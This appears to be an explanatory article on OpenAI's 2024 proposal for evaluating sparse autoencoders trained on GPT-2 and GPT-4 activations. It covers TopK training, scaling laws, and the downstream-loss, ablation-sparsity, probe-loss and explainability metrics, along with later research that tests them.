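# OpenAI's 2024 proposal for evaluating sparse autoencoders

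## Why OpenAI looked beyond reconstruction error and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can understand. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) worked out how to train very large SAEs, including one with 16 million parts for GPT-4, and then asked how to tell whether such an SAE was any good. They released the paper in June 2024 and gave an oral presentation of it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

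At the time, researchers usually evaluated an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations and how few latents it used to do so. The OpenAI team reported both measures, but said that improving them was not the ultimate objective, and also evaluated its SAEs on four other measures.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-4, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through the layers, and every layer reads the vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it holds 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which a standard formula converts into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss measures how good those predictions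 are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text, so lower is better.

Individual neurons in a neural network rarely represent just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any moment. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that if each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it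 may be possible to recover the set by looking for directions that can rebuild each vector from only a few at a time.

An SAE carries out this search. In the standard version it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, which has d numbers, and z is a much longer vector with n numbers. Each entry of z is a latent, and n is the width of the SAE. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so many latents can be exactly zero on any given token. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the active (nonzero) latents, plus a fixed offset. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, and the list of active latents describes what the model represents at that token.

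### How researchers judged SAEs before June 2024

No one has a definitive list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers relied on two metrics they could compute. The first was the mean squared error (MSE) between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. Gao and colleagues normalize this by dividing it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant guess. The second was L0, the number of latents active on a token. The two trade off because an SAE that can use more latents can reconstruct x more closely. Researchers typically plotted error against L0 and considered a new design an improvement if its curve was lower.

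Researchers who plotted reconstruction error against sparsity knew that these measures missed something. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single number to guide their work, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They tried an information-based score, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better than much sparser ones. They ended up combining manual inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction loss, and toy models where they knew the right answer.

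In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still reported having no gold standard for evaluation and called the training loss "a useful proxy". It conceded that the team's latest training improvements had aimed to lower the loss without grappling with the fact that loss was not what they ultimately cared about. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, paired L0 with a score for how much of the language model's performance remains when x̂ replaces x. They added a small study with human raters because those two metrics "do not paint the full picture". Others had therefore noticed the problem before the OpenAI team set out an argument about it and proposed a set of candidate replacement metrics.

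### From the L1 penalty to TopK

Their alternative to the standard SAE matters here because it made SAEs much easier to compare. The standard SAE learns by minimizing

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activation values and λ sets how heavily it weighs. What researchers really want to keep small is L0, but L0 is a count, and a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. L1 is the stand-in.

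The L1 penalty is an imperfect proxy for sparsity because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. This causes shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates the strength of features. If an SAE represents a single feature of strength 1 with activation a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is one half, even though an activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. In the same toy setting, a feature of strength g gets an activation of g − λ/2, or zero if g is less than λ/2. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) found that in SAEs for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original vectors in every layer but the last.

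Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule. Their encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

where TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays as it was, and the main training loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². (The idea of a k-sparse autoencoder goes back to Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey in 2013.) With no L1 term there is nothing to shrink the activations. The team tested this by freezing the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and then searching for the activation values that would rebuild the input best. In ReLU SAEs the best values tended to be higher than the ones the encoder had produced; in TopK SAEs they showed no such tilt.

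TopK's other benefit is that researchers can set L0 directly, as k. Previously, L0 was a by-product of λ, so they had to tune for it and it could vary. Anthropic's team had seen L0 fall by 30% in cases where halving the width and doubling the training time changed MSE by less than 1%. At a width of 32,768 on GPT-2 small, TopK gave lower error than ReLU at the same L0 and was comparable to DeepMind's Gated design. But TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a word central to an argument, and Gao and colleagues list this among the likely flaws of their method.

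### Training at the scale of GPT-4

The team trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, about three-quarters of the way through, and a layer five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. They expected a late layer to hold many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. They ran the models on stretches of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

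The biggest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. At that size, a large share of the latents can easily be dead, meaning they have not fired once in 10 million tokens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. An Anthropic SAE from the month before had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Two changes did the most to reduce the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. They also added a loss term that uses the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the living ones missed, which gives the dead latents a training signal again and takes about 10% more compute. In the 16-million-latent SAE, 7% of latents were dead.

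With training under control, reconstruction error fell in a predictable way. For SAEs trained to the lowest error that a given compute budget allows, the fit was

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where L is normalized MSE and C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. Raising C from one ten-millionth to one hundred-thousandth, a hundredfold increase, takes the predicted error from about 0.31 to 0.24.

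A second fit covers SAEs trained until they stop improving, and it gives the error in terms of both width and sparsity:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. It looks worse than it is. Fix k, and the left-hand exponential is simply a power of n, while the right-hand one is a floor that extra width cannot lower.

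For k = 32, whose natural logarithm is about 3.47, the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47), or about 0.20. At n = 10,000, the part of the error that depends on width is about 0.33, for a total of 0.53. At n = 100,000, that part falls to about 0.23, for a total of 0.43. Ten times as many latents therefore remove nearly a third of the error that depends on width. Because γ is negative, width helps more when k is larger. The law holds only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k gets close to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The series excludes the 16-million-latent SAE because the team lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

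The OpenAI team had not expected the curves to need a floor, because an SAE of unlimited width can rebuild its input perfectly, but the curves fit substantially worse without one. They guessed that part of the activation vector is unstructured noise, which an SAE picks up only very slowly as it grows. In a test on pure random vectors, error did fall with width far more slowly than it does on real GPT-2 activations. The floor is therefore best read as a description of the sizes the team could fit, not of SAEs of unlimited width, which are the starting point for the team's main argument.

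### The case against stopping at the curve

An SAE with k = 1, the sparsest possible setting, can use only one latent on each token. Suppose it had infinitely many latents, with directions packed so densely that one of them pointed along any possible activation vector. It could then reconstruct each vector exactly by picking that latent and scaling it to the right length. Its error would be 0 and its L0 would be 1, so no other SAE could beat it on the standard chart of reconstruction error against sparsity.

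An SAE with a separate latent for every activation direction explains nothing, because the active latent only identifies which way the activation vector pointed, and that was known before the SAE was trained. Two passages about the same subject would usually activate different latents, and nothing in the SAE would show what the passages have in common. Gao and colleagues make this argument in a footnote, where they call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later reused the example in *SAEBench* to motivate their own benchmark.

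Nobody trains an SAE like that, and a limiting case cannot show by itself that MSE misleads at realistic sizes. But a milder form of the problem does appear at those sizes. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing MSE between SAEs of different widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser information bottleneck. In the worked example above, picking out 32 latents from 10,000 takes about 307 bits, while picking out 32 from 100,000 takes about 414. The wider SAE can therefore encode considerably more information about each vector at the same L0 of 32, and one would expect that alone to reduce its error somewhat, whether or not its latents are easier to interpret. The objection does not apply to comparisons at equal width and equal L0, like the one between TopK and ReLU.

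People who train a language model mostly want its predictions, so the loss on those predictions measures what they care about. With an SAE they want the latents, and the reconstruction is mainly a means of getting them. The reconstruction loss can therefore improve while the latents stay as hard to interpret as before. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reported that many features fired with no clear pattern and that the team had no good ways to check whether an interpretation was valid.

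Gao and colleagues continued to use MSE and L0. MSE was their training loss and the subject of all their scaling laws, and they used the curve of error against L0 to make the case for TopK. But they argued that a better curve does not always mean a better SAE.

In online discussion after the release, one reader described a common feeling that using a reconstruction loss plus a penalty was not really asking the computer for what researchers wanted, and thought TopK came a step closer. One of the authors, replying to questions, acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to set k for the most interpretable result. The author also hoped that a reliable recipe would let the field reach the real limits of SAEs sooner, with less doubt about whether a particular SAE was simply a bad one.

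The four measures were meant to get closer to what people want from latents. Downstream loss is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. Probe loss is based on concepts the researchers expected to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. It is the error of the best classifier that uses one latent to detect a concept, averaged over many concepts. Explainability is how well a simple description of a latent picks out all the tokens where it fires, and only those. Ablation sparsity is the fraction of the output logits that effectively change when a single latent is set to zero.

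Gao and colleagues credit earlier work, including that of Bricken and of Cunningham, for downstream loss, and their abstract presents the other three metrics (probe loss, explainability and ablation sparsity) as new. Most of these metrics serve older aims. Bricken and colleagues had already written that a decomposition is useful if people can make sense of when each feature is active and how it affects later parts of the network, and if the features account for a significant part of what the layer does. Explainability, ablation sparsity and downstream loss are rough ways to score those conditions automatically, across SAEs far too large for anyone to read through. Probe loss matches none of the conditions, since it depends on researchers deciding beforehand which concepts a good SAE should contain.

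## How downstream loss and ablation sparsity measure effects on the model's output

Reconstruction error compares two vectors in the middle of a language model, but some differences between them may affect the model's output strongly and others hardly at all. Downstream loss and ablation sparsity instead measure effects on the output.

### Swapping in the reconstruction

To measure downstream loss, Gao and colleagues run text through the language model up to the layer where they trained the SAE. They replace each token's residual stream vector x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then run the remaining layers as usual. Those layers don't receive whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

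The team scores the damage in two ways. Delta cross-entropy is the model's loss with x̂ minus its loss with x. The subtraction matters because even the intact model has a loss well above zero, so without it a perfect SAE would appear to do harm. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of predictions at each position:

KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here v runs over the vocabulary, p(v) is the intact model's probability for token v, and q(v) is the probability after the swap. KL is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical.

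Delta cross-entropy can be zero even when KL is positive. Suppose the intact model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4 at each of two positions, and the swap changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss stays the same because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 0.8, so delta cross-entropy is zero. KL is positive because the model's predictions changed at both positions.

### Loss recovered and the objection to it

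A delta cross-entropy of 0.18 is hard to judge on its own. Earlier researchers had therefore rescaled it into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_zero is the loss after zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero. SAEBench still uses the score, and so does *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train better SAEs.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 12.0 when zero-ablated and 3.18 with an SAE in place. Loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.18) / (12.0 − 3.0), or 98%. An SAE can score this high and still miss a great deal, because the zero-ablated model is an extremely low baseline. Its loss is worse than that of guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which is about 10.8.

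Gao and colleagues proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE in it. For their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement described this as "roughly 10x less compute", and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the figure as an example of how much SAEs degrade a model's performance.

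Both numbers can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the hypothetical model would have reached a loss of 3.18 with a tenth of its training compute, then the SAE erases all the improvement from the other nine-tenths. That lost improvement is only 2% on the loss-recovered scale.

Leo Gao raised both the objection and the alternative more than a month before the OpenAI paper, in Alignment Forum comments on the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Gao, posting as leogao, guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale despite having a tiny fraction of its capabilities, and suggested measuring the equivalent loss of compute.

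Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, agreed that the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation. But Nanda thought the issue was irrelevant to their paper, which compared two kinds of SAE on the same model. A different baseline would rescale both scores without changing their order. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, said they had kept zero ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's work. Conmy also promised to include the raw losses in the revised version, dated 30 April 2024.

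Conmy also objected that the compute measure requires knowing how smaller language models perform, which takes a lot of compute, and thought it would not transfer well between parts of a model. Gao answered that smaller models need little compute compared with the big one and often exist already, and that any measure based on reconstruction has trouble with transfer. Conmy then withdrew the point about transfer.

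Nanda was right that the choice of baseline cannot change how SAEs rank on the same activations. The objection to the baseline applies to absolute claims, such as the claim that an SAE captures 98% of what a model does. Conmy's worry about cost matters most outside the large labs, because nobody without access to GPT-4 and the smaller models related to it can check the 10% figure.

### Where downstream loss and reconstruction error part

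For SAEs that differ only in width, downstream loss provides little information beyond MSE. With L0 fixed, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking MSE to both KL and delta cross-entropy, so ranking the SAEs by any of the three gives the same order.

MSE and downstream loss can diverge when the activation function or the number of latents used changes. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128 and the same MSE, TopK SAEs worsened the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did. Comparing MSE alone would therefore understate TopK's advantage. The GPT-4 results went in the same direction, though the team had less confidence in those runs. In the June 2024 version of the paper, but not the ICLR version, Gao and colleagues gave another exception. If a trained TopK SAE uses many more latents than it did in training, its MSE gets substantially worse, while downstream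 loss worsens less.

In GPT-2 small, normalized MSE rises through most of the network and then falls in the last two layers, where downstream loss is worst. Someone choosing a layer by MSE could therefore pick one where the SAE degrades the model's output most.

In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, and SAEs reconstruct it very well by normalized MSE. Yet replacing the model's vectors with SAE reconstructions damages its prediction from the first token more than its predictions from later ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the first vector's length serves as a target for later tokens' attention. An SAE could reproduce that large component accurately and still lose the smaller part that the model needs to predict the second token.

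The same kind of problem turned out to be widespread. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few unusually large values account for much of the variation in the activations. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost exactly, which flatters their overall score. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

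error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the multiplier was about 890. The SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Dropping the first token fixed the imbalance in Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the SAEs did up to 44% less damage to the model at the same sparsity. OpenAI's team scaled every input vector to the same length, and Delisle and Tan found that such normalization greatly reduces the distortion in some released SAEs.

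Downstream loss can therefore reveal errors that MSE does not. But it doesn't rule out the useless k = 1 SAE of unlimited width, which has a downstream loss of zero because it reconstructs its input perfectly.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) shows this weakness in practice. A short round of extra training aimed at the model's predictions significantly reduced the cross-entropy loss added by the autoencoder. Several ways of doing this gave similar gains, but the gains were not additive, which Karvonen took as a sign that the methods all corrected the same easy error. Scores on SAEBench's concept-based tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

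### How ablation sparsity works

Gao and colleagues base ablation sparsity on a hypothesis they credit to Anthropic researchers, that if a language model's computations are sparse, its natural features should have sparse effects as well as being active only occasionally. They had seen examples that fit this hypothesis, including a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on text inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and raises the logits of tokens that close the quotation. Removing this latent should mainly affect those few tokens.

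To turn this into a score, the team picks a token and sets one of its latents to zero. They record how much every logit changes, at that token and at later ones, for T = 16 positions in all. At each position they subtract the median change, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. With V tokens in the vocabulary, this gives a list of V·T numbers, or about 804,000 for GPT-2. They then compute

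(L1 / L2)² / (V·T)

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. If m of the changes are equally large and the rest are zero, (L1/L2)² is exactly m, so the team calls it an effective number of tokens affected. Dividing by V·T turns it into a fraction. Here is that last calculation for lists of only four changes:

| Changes | L1 | L2² | (L1/L2)² | Divided by 4 |
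|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

(At a single position, subtracting the median would wipe out four equal changes. But signs make no difference to L1 and L2, so (1, 1, −1, −1) also scores 1, and its median is already zero.)

Doubling every change leaves the score alone. It measures how widely an effect spreads, whatever its size.

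For SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, latents scored between 10% and 14%. Ablating the residual stream's 768 channels one at a time gave 60%. Random numbers from a bell curve would score about 2/π, or 64%, so a single channel's effect is almost as spread out as noise. Latents have much sparser effects, but 10% to 14% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still some 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position.

Part of that may come from the formula. If ablating a latent moves one logit by 10 and each of 50,000 others by 0.1, half of them up and half down, one big effect stands out. The score is still about 0.84, because the small changes add up to far more than the large one in the L1 norm. The formula also gives equal weight to a token the model would never predict and one it was about to choose.

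Wider SAEs generally had latents with sparser effects, as did SAEs with larger k, although larger k makes latents harder to explain with token patterns. The trend with k reversed at k = 512. When k is that close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, an SAE can do well by learning directions used on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues noticed that these latents were also harder to interpret.

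### Sparse effects and interpretable effects

The k = 512 result is some evidence that latents with sparser effects tend to be more interpretable, but it is one informal observation at an extreme setting. The formula doesn't depend on what the affected tokens mean, so a latent that only raised the logits of three unrelated tokens would get an excellent score.

Layer depth can also change the ablation sparsity score. Effects were sparser in later layers of GPT-2 small, possibly because fewer layers remain to spread them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a matching pattern in other models, where deleting a latent in an early layer disrupted the layers that followed, while deleting one in a late layer changed the output directly. Comparisons of ablation sparsity are safest between SAEs at the same layer.

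Cho and colleagues studied latents that fire on only one word and its variants, where the expected effect is obvious. Deleting one lowered the logit for its word in 178 of 208 layer conditions, so the simplest interpretable latents usually have the effect their description suggests. The size of the effect depended on who had trained the SAE. With LlamaScope, a publicly released family of SAEs, the word recovered most of its former rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time.

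Other interpretable latents have no fixed set of output tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting logit changes. These changes mostly pointed in different directions from one context to another when the latent was one the model used for tasks such as finding an earlier run of random words and copying the word that followed it.

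This does not contradict OpenAI's hypothesis, because "diffuse" here describes variation across contexts. A copying latent might raise the logit of a single word in each passage, and a different word every time. Each ablation would then have a sparse effect, and the latent would have a clear function. But averaging its logit changes over many passages before computing the score would make the effect appear dense.

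A large ablation effect can also come from the SAE rather than the model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Many of the top latents jointly reconstructed the dominant direction. Each also added components in other directions, which the rest cancelled out, so removing one latent left the others' components uncancelled.

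### The choice of token

A latent fires on many tokens, so researchers who ablate it must choose where to measure the effect. They often choose the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, pointed out that this token depends on the SAE, so researchers comparing two SAEs may measure the same latent at different tokens.

Noël trained six TopK SAEs each on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. The SAEs in each set started from the same random initialization, so that a given latent would mean the same thing in all of them, and each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Noël then ablated latents and measured the KL divergence in the model's next-token predictions. A latent's strongest token was the same in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, where chance would give 3.5%, and 11.3% of the time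 on Gemma-3-1B.

When Noël measured each SAE at its own strongest tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in the results for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for Gemma-3-1B. Measuring the same latents at shared tokens cut this to 0.0% and 2.4%. The Gemma-3-1B result is less certain because a different rule for picking the shared tokens left 6.3%. The SAEs were also small, trained on 12 million tokens each. But SAEs that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B also disagreed about which tokens were strongest. Across 15 pairs, matched latents had the same strongest token only 30% to 48% of the time.

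OpenAI's procedure largely avoids this problem. The team starts from a token and ablates the latents there, so the choice of where to measure a latent does not depend on where it fires most strongly. If they used the same tokens for every SAE, their comparisons already had the shared positions that Noël recommends. They do not state how they chose the tokens. If they chose at random, latents that fire often would count more in the average than rare ones, which could partly explain why the score worsens at k = 512.

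Noël's results also suggest that the choice of token matters within a single SAE. In one run on Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effect size. OpenAI's score ignores effect size, and no one has tested whether the spread of an effect varies as much between tokens, so it is hard to say how much the 10–14% would change with a different sample of text.

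## How probe loss and explainability test what latents represent

Downstream loss and ablation sparsity measure an SAE's effect on the model's output, but a latent can have a sharp effect on the output and still mean nothing to a person. Gao and colleagues used two further measures to test meaning. They measured probe loss by looking for a latent to match each of a set of familiar concepts, and explainability by looking for a simple description of each latent.

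### Looking for known concepts

The team put together 61 yes-or-no tasks. Some examples are the sentiment of an Amazon review, whether a comment is toxic, whether a person is a politician, and whether a text is in Greek. For each task they compute

min over i, w, b of E[ −y ln σ(w z_i + b) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w z_i + b)) ]

Here y is the correct label (1 or 0), z_i is the value of latent i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy of a classifier whose only input is z_i. For each task, the team fits the weight w and the bias b separately for every latent and keeps the latent with the lowest loss. It then averages these lowest losses over the 61 tasks.

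If half the labels in a task are 1, a classifier that ignores the text gets a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. On GPT-4, the best single channels of the residual stream averaged 0.600, which is not much better and corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 55%. The GPT-4 SAEs beat the residual channels, and their scores improved throughout training even though they weren't trained on the labels. In the SAE with 16 million latents, the relevant latents started to develop after about 10 billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs with the same L0, and both did far better than residual channels.

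In the formula, z_i is the latent's value before TopK chooses which latents to keep, so a latent could be the best detector of French without ever being among the k active latents on a French text. A low probe loss means that the encoder has a direction for the concept, but not that the SAE keeps that latent when it represents a token.

Taking the best latent also gives a wider SAE more chances to score well, since adding a latent can lower the minimum loss but never raise it. Gao and colleagues don't report this effect, which is inferred from the formula. Some of the improvement with width may come from having more latents to choose from. The residual-channel baseline doesn't rule this out, since there are far fewer channels than latents.

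Gao and colleagues admit that the measure is "quite noisy" and relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The score also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Of the 61 tasks, 21 concern two-word phrases such as "blood pressure" and "prime factors", and nine concern the language of a text, so these two groups make up about half of the average. Other tasks come from a benchmark of moral judgments, and a model may have no single direction for those. An SAE might also have separate latents for French news and French speeches. Each would be a mediocre detector of French, even if that division matched how the model represents French.

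### Detecting a concept and affecting the output

A latent that detects a concept well may have no effect on how the model uses that concept. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a simple example in which two activation values are always equal, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first value predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that value alone doesn't affect the output.

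Guo and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice, using one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They fitted linear probes that predicted the log-probability of the model's answer from a latent's direction, then used the probes to predict the effect of ablating that latent. Among ablations that had any effect, the probes got the direction of the change right only 17–35% of the time. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right 91–97% of the time.

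The probes did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the latents never fired. But they also did badly at predicting the effect of steering, in which the researchers push the activation at that last token along a latent's direction. For a typical latent, the gradient-based estimate of the effect was only 2.8–4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient.

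These probes predicted the model's output, whereas OpenAI's predict human labels, so the percentages are not error rates for probe loss. But both kinds of probe use only naturally occurring activations, so neither can show what would happen if someone changed an activation. A low probe loss is therefore good evidence that a latent carries information about a concept, but weak evidence that the model uses the latent.

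### Why explanations need precision as well as recall

Explainability doesn't require a list of concepts, but it does require a way to tell a good description from a bad one. OpenAI had already tried to automate this for individual neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write the explanations. Leo Gao, who also worked on that project, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still scored highly.

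Two quantities make the problem clear:

- Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation predicts.
- Precision is the share of the explanation's predictions on which the latent really is active.

Suppose a latent activates only on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", and a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them after those words. The explanation "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. According to Gao and colleagues, the 2023 score depended disproportionately on recall, and this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become rarer and more specific.

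Other researchers who checked the 2023 explanations did not find high recall either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's assessment and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

OpenAI's team considered it extremely expensive to measure precision using GPT-4's predictions, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a much cheaper method that Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had developed for neurons. N2G describes a latent as a set of short token patterns, some with wildcards.

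### How Neuron to Graph works

The team takes a random sample of up to 16 places where the latent fires, and does the following for each:

1. Find the shortest stretch of text ending at that token that still produces at least half of the original activation. For "Whatever happens, please don't stop", it might be "don't stop".
2. Replace tokens in the stretch with a meaningless padding token. If the latent doesn't need a particular token, that position becomes a wildcard.
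3. Insert a padding token at the beginning to see whether the latent depends on absolute position in the text.

The team stores the resulting patterns in a trie, a tree that a program can search backwards from any token to see whether the preceding text fits. They then measure recall on up to 16 other activations. To measure precision, they check how often the latent is active on tokens that the patterns match.

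Foote and colleagues used only the text that activated each neuron most strongly. A random sample is a harder test because it includes weak activations, which often fit a pattern less clearly. Results vary greatly between latents. The June 2024 version of Gao and colleagues' paper shows one latent with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another with 0.06 and 0.05. The first latent's patterns are almost always right when they match, but they miss nearly half of its activations.

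At the same width and a similar L0, N2G explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of explanations of ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. That makes sense because TopK sets small values to zero, and weak activations that fit no pattern lower recall.

A low N2G score can mean that a latent is incoherent or that its meaning doesn't fit into a short token pattern. The team found latents in GPT-4 that respond to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The patterns N2G builds from sixteen examples are unlikely to cover all the ways of expressing such a concept. The team also scored 400 latents per SAE using a language model as the explainer, but found it hard to see a trend in the results.

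Low precision is also ambiguous. If text fits the explanation but doesn't activate the latent, the explanation may be too broad, or the latent may miss some instances of the concept it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguished these cases without using an explanation. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

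The new passages seem to have been fair tests. Human raters who didn't know which passages were which judged 79% of those that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. So some latents that look easy to interpret have gaps in what they activate on.

Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs had larger gaps on average, across seven kinds of SAE. In OpenAI's results, wider SAEs were easier to explain with N2G. Both can be true, because a latent that fires on only a few exact wordings of an idea is easy to describe with a token pattern but misses the other wordings. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the latents they sampled from million-latent SAEs, mostly because these were too rare or didn't fire on shortened text. Their trend therefore describes the more common and simpler latents.

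### Running the model on explanations

A latent can be easy to explain but contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions, and an SAE can have low downstream loss even if nobody understands its latents. Gao and colleagues therefore combined explainability and downstream loss in a test they call explanation reconstruction. They replace the value of every latent with the value its N2G explanation predicts, decode the result into an activation vector, and measure the model's loss.

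N2G's predicted value s may be on the wrong scale, so the team multiplies it by

E[sa] / E[s²]

where a is the latent's true value. This is the multiplier that makes the squared error between prediction and truth as small as possible. It also penalizes broad explanations. In the example above, suppose s is 1 at all 1,000 instances of "stop", while a is 1 at only 50 of them and 0 elsewhere. The multiplier is 50/1,000, or 0.05, so the simulated latent has only a twentieth of its proper strength in the places where it should fire.

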